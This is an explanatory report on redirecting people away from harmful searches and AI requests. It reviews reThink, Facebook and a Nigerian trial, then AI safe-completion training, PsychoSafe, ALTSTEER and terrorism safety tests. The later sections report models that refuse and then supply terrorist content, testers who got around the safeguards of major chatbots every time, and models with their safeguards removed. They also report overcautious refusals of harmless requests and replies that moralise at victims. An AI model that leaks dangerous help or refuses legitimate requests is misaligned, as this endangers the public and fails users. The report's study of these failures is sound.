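Prichard also helped evaluate reThink, a scheme to discourage people from looking for child sexual abuse material on Pornhub in the UK. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, ran it with two British charities, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. The Internet Watch Foundation built the scheme's chatbot. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation runs Stop It Now, an anonymous service for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children.

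According to *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), from February 2021 anyone whose search contained a term on Aylo's list saw a message saying that such material is illegal and giving details of Stop It Now. From March 2022, a simple chatbot with prewritten replies appeared alongside the message. About four in five people who used it only pressed its buttons.

The scheme appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023. It led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, about one visit for every 5,700 times it appeared. The foundation could trace 68 calls or online chats from 46 people to the scheme.

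These rates are approximate. The Internet Watch Foundation counted 2.77 million chatbot sessions, but one of Aylo's sources gave 2.19 million for the same period, which would mean one visit for every 4,500 showings. Both figures count sessions or devices instead of people. Someone who searched on a phone and a laptop, or who came back in a private browsing window, would count more than once, so the share of people who sought help was higher than the share of showings that led to a visit, by an unknown amount.

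#### Did the searches fall because of the chatbot?

The share of Pornhub's UK searches that triggered the warning fell over the two years. Scanlan and colleagues believe that reThink was at least partly responsible, while accepting that other things may have contributed. To isolate the chatbot, they compared the same month in three years:

| Month | What users saw | Searches triggering the warning, per 100,000 |
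|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | warning only | 101 |
| July 2022 | warning and chatbot | 80 |
| July 2023 | warning only, chatbot switched off | 88 |

The share was a fifth lower with the chatbot than in the previous July, and rose again when the operators switched it off, as one would expect if the chatbot were working. But only about a third of the fall was reversed, when a full reversal would have brought the figure back to about 101. The rest of the fall probably had another cause, unless the chatbot's effect lasted after it was switched off.

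Even that third is uncertain, because the operators rewrote the warning in May and June 2023, so people who saw it in July 2023 read a different text from those who saw it in July 2021. When the chatbot returned in August, the share of searches was not significantly different from that in the original warning-only period. Scanlan and colleagues stress that the last two phases were short.

The effect of the warning itself is harder still to judge. The evaluators had planned to compare searches before and after the warning appeared, but their data began in July 2021, five months after its launch. They also had no control group, such as users in another country who saw no warning. The decline could therefore reflect Aylo's other safety measures or a change in who was using the site. Some users may also have learned which words set off the warning and switched to others.

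Scanlan and colleagues also looked for signs of deterrence within individual sessions. Of almost 2.2 million sessions with at least one warning, 82 per cent had only one, and they called these the "desist" group. This doesn't establish that the warning deterred anyone, because a session with exactly one warning by definition has no second search that triggered it. Some of these users may have been put off for good, while others may have typed an ambiguous term by accident, found nothing, or gone elsewhere. In a "persist" group of 5,637 sessions, users carried on despite the warnings.

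Some people may have gone to other websites or the dark web instead, which would be displacement, but the evaluators could not see what anyone did there. On Pornhub itself, more than a third of the sessions with a warning began with a search that triggered it. These users typically stayed to watch other videos on the site. That may be a good outcome if legal material replaced illegal material, but they may also have searched elsewhere later.

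#### Who asked for help?

Requests for information declined faster during the project than the number of times the message was shown did. The same people were seeing the same message repeatedly, which may explain the faster decline. Those most willing to ask for help may also have done so early.

The 68 contacts were a tiny share of the helpline's total, which averaged about 920 a month. The real number may have been higher, because the foundation could identify only people who mentioned a chatbot or a warning. However, some of the 68 said they had seen the chatbot or warning on another site. The chatbot had a larger effect on web traffic, supplying around a fifth of new visitors to the foundation's UK landing page.

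Only some of the people who made contact wanted help to change their behaviour, and several of them came back more than once. Others were in a panic and thought the police were about to arrest them. Some wanted technical support to get rid of the warning, and became angry when staff could not remove it. A few called to waste the staff's time or for sexual gratification. Counting all of these contacts as successful referrals would overstate what the scheme achieved, though it may have achieved a great deal for the people who wanted help.

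People used the chatbot most at around 10 pm, but the helpline closed at 9 pm from Monday to Thursday and at 5 pm on Fridays, and did not open at weekends. Someone who was ready to talk when they searched would often have had to wait until at least the next day.

The chatbot also handled unexpected input badly. Scanlan and colleagues read 132 conversations and judged that it had mishandled about half of those in which users typed messages. Many of these users were angry and insisted that they had done nothing wrong. One asked how to leave the page after searching for "child" by accident.

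### Facebook's two studies

*New Models for Deploying Counterspeech*, by Erin Saltman, Farshad Kooti and Karly Vockery, describes two quite different studies that aimed to measure more than views and clicks. The researchers worked on them with Facebook and organisations that counter extremism.

The first was an A/B test, which compares users who are shown something with users who are not. The audience was a small number of high-risk people who had engaged with Islamist terrorist content. The researchers compared how often users broke Facebook's rules before and after seeing counter-speech, meaning posts and videos that argue against extremism. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2024), a review of the research, reports that the material worked only for the higher-risk people within the target audience. The researchers saw no sign that counter-speech made people more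 extreme.

This is stronger evidence than a click-through rate because the outcome is people's behaviour and there was a comparison group. The comparison is especially important for high-risk users, because people selected after a burst of rule-breaking will often break fewer rules later whatever the platform shows them. Comparing them with a group that saw no message shows how much of the drop would have happened anyway. The lack of benefit among lower-risk users is not surprising, since people who rarely break the rules have little room to improve.

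Violations are a weak measure of interest in terrorist content. A fall could mean that people lost interest, but they might also have become more careful or moved to Telegram, which Facebook's records would not cover.

The second study examined the "get-help" module, which sent people searching for white supremacist and neo-Nazi terms to groups that help people leave such movements. It launched in 2019 with Life After Hate in the United States and Exit Australia. Gizmodo Australia summarised Moonshot's evaluation of the pilot, which covered a period between November 2019 and March 2020. The keyword list had 191 terms, including "heil hitler" and the name of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen. A prompt told users that their search might be associated with dangerous groups and offered a link.

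Facebook showed the prompt 57,523 times, and people clicked on it 2,288 times, or 4 per cent. Twenty-five of them had a conversation with one of the organisations, about 1 per cent of those who clicked and one for every 2,300 prompts. Some of the others who clicked were probably students or journalists who did not need the service.

These conversations had no control group, so it is unclear how many of the 25 would have found help on their own. It is also unclear from the figures whether any of them left a movement. Even so, 25 conversations could be worthwhile for a service of this kind. If only two or three led someone to leave a violent group, that would seem to justify showing a prompt to thousands of uninterested people.

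The rate is not really comparable with reThink's, though it looks much better than the one person the foundation could identify for every 60,000 showings. Life After Hate knew who had arrived from Facebook only if someone tracked or asked, while Stop It Now depended on callers mentioning what they had seen. Admitting to a search for child abuse material, even anonymously, may also be harder than talking about an interest in the far right.

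Facebook expanded the scheme well before anyone had shown that it changed behaviour. By February 2022 it was running in Germany and Indonesia as well, and Facebook was adding the UK and Pakistan, according to Police Professional's *Facebook to redirect users away from extremist searches* (2022). Facebook said research had found that positive counter-speech was among the most effective ways to combat extremist views. Its own A/B test showed a benefit only for higher-risk users, which gives that claim limited support.

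### A randomised trial in Nigeria

The largest experiment in this area tested whether a video could stop people from posting ethnic hatred on X, formerly Twitter. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, identified 73,136 Nigerian users who had posted, reposted or liked hateful content about the country's ethnic groups at least twice. They grouped users who often mentioned one another into clusters, then randomly assigned each cluster to see the video or not. They also randomly switched some individuals to the other group to study whether the effects spread between users.

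In the 42-second video, Nigerian musicians, actors and a comedian from several ethnic groups asked viewers to stop posting hate because it contributes to violence "and makes us all less safe". It ran as an advert for 20 weeks, from November 2023 to April 2024. A language model trained on Nigerian posts then scored what everyone in the trial had posted.

People in the group assigned to the video made 2.5 per cent fewer hateful posts than the control group, but X's advertising system delivered the video to only 45.8 per cent of them. If the video affected only those who received it, it reduced their hateful posts by about 5.5 per cent. About three-quarters of the reduction remained from May to August 2024, after the adverts had ended.

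These effects are small, but the random assignment makes them more believable than reThink's much larger fall in searches. With over 70,000 people, the two groups should have been alike in everything except the video, and Jahani and colleagues had specified publicly which main outcomes they would measure before analysing the data. Evidence that effects last is also rare in this literature, because few evaluators look at behaviour months later.

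What the video changed is less certain. The users assigned to it posted 4.6 per cent less of everything, so there is no sign that the posts they did make were less hateful on average. Those who received the advert saw it more than 50 times each on average, based on total showings. Some may have grown tired of it and spent less time on X. Showing the control group an unrelated advert equally often would have helped to separate the effect of the message from the effect of annoyance.

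The campaign reduced hateful posts by 3.2 per cent among users whose share of hateful posts had been below average, but there was no significant change among those with a worse record. In Facebook's study, by contrast, only the higher-risk users responded. But the two studies define risk differently, and even the mildest users in Nigeria had engaged with hateful content twice, so it is too early to conclude that committed people respond to a different kind of message than other users do.

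Jahani and colleagues found that the video might affect the worst offenders indirectly. They looked at 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts the participants had often shared. For every extra percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the video, participants reposted its hateful content 2.9 per cent less. People outside the trial reposted it 2.1 per cent less, which was not quite significant. Multiplying this effect by the share of each account's audience actually assigned to the video gives an average drop of about 53 per cent, but that figure depends on the effect growing steadily with exposure and deserves less confidence than the direct results.

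The trial's biggest limitation as evidence about redirection is its timing. The researchers chose people based on what they had posted up to two years earlier, and the video appeared while they were scrolling through their feeds. The trial shows that a short message can change behaviour slightly and for some months, but not whether the same message would work better or worse if it appeared just as someone was looking for something harmful.

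### Deterrence, later conduct and accepting help

GIFCT's *Content-Sharing Algorithms, Processes, and Positive Interventions Working Group Part 2* (2021), a report from an industry-backed forum against online terrorism, lists deterring people from harm and getting them to disengage as separate aims. It also warns that practitioners sometimes mistake reaching the right audience for influencing it. The studies here also suggest that a message can stop a search without changing what the person does the following week, and that either effect can occur without anyone asking for help.

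| Programme | Deterring the search | Later conduct | Accepting help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts against DDoS attacks | not measured | no consistent change in attacks | not measured |
| reThink | searches fell, cause uncertain | unknown outside Pornhub | 46 people identified |
| Facebook's A/B test | not measured | improved among higher-risk users | not measured |
| Facebook's search module | not measured | not measured | 25 conversations |
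| Nigerian video | not applicable | 2.5% fewer hateful posts | not applicable |

None of the programmes has good evidence in all three columns. reThink comes closest, but its outcomes moved in different directions. Searches became less common over the two years of the project, which the evaluators welcomed, but the share of people who asked the chatbot for information after seeing it also fell considerably after the first three months. Whether reThink looks successful therefore depends on whether it is judged by searches or by requests for help.

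The aims can also conflict when a message is being designed. A stern legal warning may be enough to make a person close the page, but it frightened several of reThink's callers so much that they rang mainly to find out whether they were in trouble. The friendlier Dutch adverts got more clicks but did not clearly reduce the number of attacks. Designers therefore need to decide which outcome they want before choosing the wording, and then measure it directly. Trials of crisis-line referrals measure the outcome directly more often, since researchers can ask people afterwards whether they made contact.

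## How do AI assistants redirect people who send dangerous requests?

The developer of an AI assistant has to decide what the assistant will withhold and what it will offer instead, without a list of the requests it will receive.

Two methods from 2026 raised the share of AI models' replies containing a referral or a safer alternative by 30 and 50 percentage points, though one of them also increased the amount of dangerous detail in the alternatives. Researchers graded the replies but did not follow the people who receive them.

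### Detecting a dangerous request

A language model handles slang and misspellings better than a keyword list because it responds to the meaning of a request. In many assistants, the model that writes the reply also does much of the detecting. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, learn the company's safety rules in training and apply them while they reason about a request.

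A company can also run a separate classifier, a model that only labels text. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, checks both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. If a classifier checks one message at a time, it will miss a danger that emerges over several, such as when a user mentions wanting to die and then asks about mixing cleaning products. Checking the whole conversation can connect the two messages, but it means more text to process and more chances to mistake something harmless for a danger.

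Any detector makes two kinds of mistake: it lets some dangerous requests through and stops some harmless ones. Telling a model to be more careful may simply exchange one kind for the other. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this on 13 models by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They borrowed a measure from signal detection theory:

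d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of dangerous requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests and 10 of 100 harmless ones. After a stricter instruction, it refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 20 of the harmless ones. In both cases d′ is 2.12, so the model refuses more readily but is no better at telling the two apart.

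Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same in practice. All 13 models refused more readily when the system prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′, which depended mostly on the model. They gave the three most advanced models only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence for those models is weaker. The results suggest that developers need a better model or classifier to improve detection, because sterner instructions alone won't do it.

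### The possible replies

The choice of reply comes next. Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars.

| Reply | What the user might get |
|---|---|
| Plain refusal | One sentence declining to help |
| Safe completion | A broad overview of how thieves work, without instructions |
| Harmless alternative task | An offer to compare steering locks or write a parking checklist |
| Referral | Details of a debt advice service, if the user has mentioned stealing a car to pay off a loan |
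| Action on the account | A warning or suspension, if the user keeps asking how to take a particular neighbour's car |

An assistant can combine several of these in one reply. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, OpenAI's models may give a broad overview of car thieves' methods, but should decline even that if the user clearly states an intent to do harm. The assistant should therefore refuse the user with the loan and refer them to the debt service, but it can give the overview to a novelist or a worried car owner.

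Unlike the other replies, suspending an account ends the company's chance to offer the user anything later. A company may also consider reporting a user to the police, which is a much more serious step than declining to answer.

### Training a model to give safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues, all at OpenAI, illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical information about setting off fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The model responded to the apparent intention, although the danger lay in the information itself.

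Safe-completion training is based on the safety of the assistant's reply rather than the request. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal behaviour around "meaningful facilitation", which means whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The training has two stages.

OpenAI first trains the assistant on examples. To produce them, it gives a model a request and the relevant safety policy, and tells the model to choose whether to answer directly, give a safe completion, or refuse and offer alternatives. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The assistant then trains on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the policy's content.

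The model then practises by trial and error. It writes replies, and two automated graders score each one between 0 and 1, for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h). The reward is the product of the two scores:

r = h × s

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's interests in another way, such as with a clear explanation and a useful alternative. Here is how the formula might treat four replies to the question about car theft, with invented scores:

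| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Overview with a little too much detail | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| One-line refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Broad overview with advice on locks | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The broad overview scores highest, as OpenAI intended, but the slightly unsafe overview also scores much higher than the one-line refusal. If the model cannot find a reply that is both safe and useful, the formula can therefore favour one that reveals a little too much. How often that happens depends on how heavily the safety grader penalises small violations.

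#### What OpenAI's tests found

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, more than half of them about illegal behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. They also compared two smaller experimental models that differed only in their safety training, so this second comparison is the better test of the method.

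GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points on openly malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on the unclear requests and made little difference elsewhere, though it led to slightly worse results on openly malicious requests about illegal behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious.

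The new training also raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores one point, general safety advice two, and a concrete alternative three. The gain therefore mostly reflects that the model now adds something after declining, as OpenAI trained it to do. It does not show that anyone with malicious intentions found the addition helpful.

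Human reviewers also preferred the new replies. They compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the other model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and the other answer more helpful in 30 per cent. These judgements are more independent than the automated grades, but the reviewers had not sent the requests themselves.

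The new models' unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than those of older models, a difference that a count of refusals would not show. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects which requests a model answers. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that a model answered more of the harmless requests that look dangerous if its training examples gave only the reason for declining, without a stock phrase such as "I can't assist with that". Replacing the stock phrase with 15 different ones, some formal and some empathetic, helped less than leaving it out.

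### PsychoSafe: borrowing from crisis counselling

OpenAI's reward relies on graders to recognise a constructive alternative. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) instead sets out a structure for replies, based on how counsellors deliver unwelcome messages. Each reply has four parts: a kind but clear refusal, a small step to calm the person or help them reflect, a referral to a suitable service, and a short supportive closing. The approach varies with the subject, so replies about suicide draw on psychological first aid and safety planning, while those about drugs draw on motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change.

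Researchers collected 8,019 prompts about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons, and violence from publicly available safety test sets. They paired the prompts with only 14 replies, written by hand and checked by an expert in psychology, so hundreds of different prompts shared the same answer.

Barmina and colleagues tried two ways of using this material on Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model. The first was a long system prompt that described the four-part reply and included helplines and examples. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on about 7,000 of the pairs. A larger model graded replies to 500 held-out prompts, 100 on each subject.

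| | Basic prompt | PsychoSafe prompt | Fine-tuned model, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that refused | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Replies with a referral | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Relevance, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall quality, out of 100 | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |

The PsychoSafe prompt explicitly asks for referrals and psychological technique, and these account for about 15 of the 20 points it added to the overall score. This shows that the model can follow the scheme, but Barmina and colleagues accept that it would take a study of real users to find out whether the scheme helps anyone.

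The fine-tuned model gave less relevant responses because it had learned a template too well. It treated some factual questions as emergencies and recommended unsuitable services. Sometimes it responded to a victim or witness as if they were planning the crime and urged them to reflect on their behaviour. Someone who asks what to do about a violent partner needs practical help, and moral advice could discourage them from asking again.

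The PsychoSafe prompt also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which combines harmless requests that look dangerous with unsafe requests in similar words, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 63 to 78.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless ones almost doubled, from 12.4 to 24 per cent. The model became more cautious but no better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, since d′, the measure Gupta and Tanwisuth use, was 1.49 with the basic prompt and 1.50 with the PsychoSafe prompt.

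The fine-tuned model complied with none of the 403 unsafe requests from another test, SORRY-Bench, but without a system prompt it refused only 17 per cent of XSTest's unsafe requests, compared with 59 per cent for the original model. Barmina and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the training data, which covers five subjects. That may be part of the reason, but SORRY-Bench also includes many subjects outside those five. Whatever the cause, the model's near-perfect results on familiar material did not carry over to similar requests in a different style. PsychoSafe also covers only English, single messages, and services in the United States and Britain.

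### ALTSTEER: steering a reply as the model writes it

Retraining a model is expensive. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead alters a model's internal activity while it writes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and particular directions in those numbers correspond roughly to particular kinds of behaviour. Adding a little of one direction makes the corresponding behaviour more likely.

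They calculated a refusal direction and an alternative direction. The refusal direction is the model's average internal state on harmful requests it refused minus its average state on harmful requests it answered. To get the alternative direction, they asked the model to respond to the same harmful requests in two styles, a bare refusal and a refusal with a reason and a safe suggestion, and took the difference between its average states. They then removed the part of the alternative direction that overlapped with the refusal direction.

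ALTSTEER first measures how closely the model's state on reading a request aligns with the refusal direction. If the average alignment is positive, steering begins; otherwise the model answers as usual. The refusal direction starts strong and fades as the reply goes on, while the alternative direction grows, so the reply should open by declining and then move on to something useful. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the refusal strength falls from 1.5 to 0.75 by a quarter of the maximum length, while the alternative strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5.

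Kwon and colleagues tested the method on four sets of harmful requests and used GPT-4o to grade the replies. They counted how many replies offered an alternative and how many of those contained unsafe content, which they call leakage.

| | Replies with an alternative | Leakage among those replies | Replies with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, unaltered | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
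| Llama 3.1 with ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5, unaltered | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5 with ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

On Llama 3.1, ALTSTEER made safe alternatives almost three times as common. The leakage rate understates the increase in unsafe content, because it is a share of the replies that offer an alternative, and ALTSTEER produced many more of those. Out of every 100 harmful requests, about 2 originally led to an alternative with unsafe content, compared with about 13 with ALTSTEER. Some of those 13 might have received unsafe replies anyway, since the unaltered model also answered some harmful requests without offering an alternative, and the leakage figures leave those out. Even so, a developer would find it hard to accept such an increase for requests about weapons, though it might matter less for requests about, say, insults.

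Qwen2.5 already offered alternatives in response to nine in ten harmful requests, so ALTSTEER had little room to increase that share, and it made the replies slightly less safe. The method is useful mainly for models that otherwise refuse without suggesting an alternative. It barely changed ordinary abilities such as mathematics, because steering rarely switched on for harmless requests.

The leakage occurs because a longer reply that explains why something is dangerous has to mention what makes it dangerous, and an alternative to a harmful plan may resemble the plan. Leakage reached 24.9 per cent when Kwon and colleagues strengthened only the alternative direction. Strengthening only the refusal direction kept it to 5.5 per cent but produced few alternatives. ALTSTEER changes the style of the reply without checking its content. OpenAI's training grades the content, which may be why its models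 became both safer and more forthcoming, although the models and test sets differ too much for a direct comparison. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that checking and rewriting a finished reply may give better results when the extra step is practical.

### Referring people to human services

On its own, a model may refer users to helplines that are closed or no longer exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, to supply current information. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, ThroughLine maintains a constantly checked network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. When an assistant detects signs of a crisis, it routes the user to ThroughLine, which finds an available service nearby with human staff. The reThink chatbot lacked this matching and offered a single helpline with limited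 opening hours.

ThroughLine's work for the companies has covered self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. In April 2026, its founder, Elliot Taylor, said it wanted to add violent extremism. The new tool would probably combine a specialised chatbot for people who show signs of extremism with referrals to mental health services. The Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, was in talks to provide expert guidance. ThroughLine was testing the technology but had not set a release date.

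Moonshot had also hoped to move people from videos to conversations. An assistant is better placed to do this than a search advert, because the person is already talking to it. Taylor argues that people tell chatbots things they would be too embarrassed to tell another person. If the assistant ends the conversation at that point, he says, "that person might still be without support" and nobody else will know.

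The plan left important things undecided, including what follow-up people would get and whether ThroughLine would ever alert the authorities. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called the tool "a good and necessary idea" but thought its success might depend on the quality of the follow-up and of the services people were referred to. Galen Lamphere-Englund, an adviser representing the Christchurch Call, also hoped to offer it to moderators of gaming forums and to parents, who would use it on someone else's behalf. Separately, the Christchurch Call Foundation is building a test of how chatbots handle conversations about radicalisation, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

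### What the law requires

Some referrals are required by law. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. If a user expresses such thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. The company must publish the procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how many of these referrals it made. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires companies to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to show the user a notice directing them to crisis services.

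As passed, both laws require referrals only for suicide and self-harm, so a company would not have to refer someone drawn to a violent movement. The laws apply to chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with the user, and it is debatable which general-purpose assistants fit that description. California's annual count will resemble the Redirect Method's count of impressions, since it will measure how often a notice appeared, not whether anyone contacted the service.

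### How reliably do assistants decline?

A redirection can work as intended only if the assistant also withholds what is dangerous. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has done the widest testing of whether assistants withhold help with terrorism. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the organisation's pilot, which put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. About a third of replies gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily provides.

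In another 15 per cent of replies, the model refused and then supplied the content anyway. Their opening sentence makes them look like safe completions, so a test that searched only for phrases such as "I can't help" would count them as successes. These replies are a more extreme form of the leakage that Kwon and colleagues measured.

The models' compliance also depended heavily on the user's stated purpose, rising from 17 to 42 per cent when the testers presented the same request as research. OpenAI's move from judging intentions to judging replies was meant to address this weakness. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third in some other categories of weapon. Anthropic's Claude and the open Falcon3 ranked safest, so the main difference was not between open and closed models.

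The organisation published a larger test in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), three in five of more than 130 models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". If 200 of the requests were about such subjects, a model with a one in 200 chance of fully answering each would have a 63 per cent chance of failing. This strict standard is reasonable because a single answer could do great harm, but the failure rate is not the share of dangerous requests that models answer.

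The overall failure rate doesn't show how often popular assistants fail, because the 130 models tested included some whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, a process called abliteration. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that all of these modified models failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before the change and about 3 afterwards. We can't work out how the ordinary models did without knowing how many of the 130 were modified.

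Safeguards on well-known assistants have failed in tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that eight of ten popular chatbots helped when CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds planning violence. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US Congress's investigators, the GAO, found that covert testers in spring 2026 triggered the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok but got around them every time.

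The headline results of these tests measure whether models gave dangerous help, not how often a refusal came with a useful alternative or a referral. Someone using an abliterated model would probably receive neither. Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so a person refused by one assistant can try another model. It found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

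## How do the audiences and their intentions differ?

The Redirect Method aimed its adverts at a small group of people whose searches suggested sympathy for an extremist movement, whereas an AI assistant receives requests from everyone who uses it. A question that looks dangerous may come from a student, a novelist or someone thinking of suicide, and very few people who ask such questions are likely to be planning violence. A redirection therefore has to make sense mainly to people who mean no harm to others, even if its designers had attackers in mind.

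### The Redirect Method chose its audience

Green told the Brookings Institution panel that other programmes aimed at "inoculating the masses", whereas Jigsaw wanted to reach only the people in IS's audience who were susceptible to IS's message. Those people had questions about the group, and some hoped to find a cause or somewhere to belong. Frenett added that the audience included naive 13- to 15-year-olds who would click on almost anything if it was presented the right way.

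According to the Washington Institute, the 2019 American campaign targeted a broader audience, including people whose searches suggested they wanted to join a violent movement or commit an extremist act. The adverts offered these people videos too, though a video is less useful to someone who has already decided to attack than to someone with questions.

An AI assistant cannot pick its audience the way the Redirect Method does, because the same service that receives an occasional question about poisons also helps people with homework and spreadsheets.

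### Who asks dangerous-looking questions?

Suppose that someone asks an assistant how people smuggle knives into football stadiums.

| Who might ask | Why |
|---|---|
| A curious person | They have just read about a stabbing at a match |
| A student | They are writing an essay on crowd safety |
| A novelist | They need a plausible scene |
| A security manager | They want to find gaps in the searches at the gate |
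| Someone testing the assistant | They want to see whether it refuses |
| Someone in distress | They witnessed an attack and are afraid to go back |
| Someone with a grievance | They hate the rival fans and imagine taking revenge |
| Someone planning harm | They intend to take a knife to Saturday's match |

All eight could type the same words. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, gives similar pairs of motives for a single question. For example, someone who asks how to make a fire without matches may be preparing for a camping trip or may want to burn evidence of a crime.

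The groups overlap, and a person can move between them. A man with a grievance against his employer may start by asking how other people have coped with unfair dismissal and only later think about revenge.

### How common is each group?

The best figures from AI companies concern people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group.

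Such estimates are easily distorted because the conversations are so rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would amount to 0.1 per cent of users, two-thirds of the figure reported for suicide. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers.

Less evidence is available about users who bring up violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several reasons people do so, including the news, fear, anger, fiction and history, and describes what the company does about users who may be planning violence. It does not estimate how many such users there are.

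The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). Even if a thousand others went undiscovered for each of these, there would be about 11,000 plots in almost two years. At OpenAI's rate, 100 million users would include 150,000 people with signs of suicidal planning in a single week. ICCT's count leaves out people who want to hurt a partner or a colleague, so it understates violence as a whole, but the gap in this rough comparison is so wide that distress is almost certainly more common than violent intent.

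#### What chat logs add

Researchers have also studied large public collections of conversations, each with an unusual set of users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines 777,453 English conversations from 2023, collected on websites where people try out and compare models. Adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early in these conversations, as expected from people testing a system. This confirms that testers can make up a noticeable part of the traffic, but ordinary users don't usually open by trying to break the assistant.

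WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, is closer to everyday use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which studies the fiction and erotica in WildChat, calls it probably the best public dataset. But WildChat contains more heavy users than a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, so it may overrepresent whatever those users like to do.

*ShareChat* (2025) covers conversations from five chatbots. Between 6.8 and 9.7 per cent contained toxic messages from users, depending on the detection method. The figure was 3 to 4 per cent for the search assistant Perplexity and 11 to 13 per cent for Grok, so the mix of users or uses varies between products. "Toxicity" here covers anything rude or disrespectful, so these figures don't measure dangerous requests. They include users who only swear at a chatbot, and probably miss those who politely ask for an untraceable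 poison.

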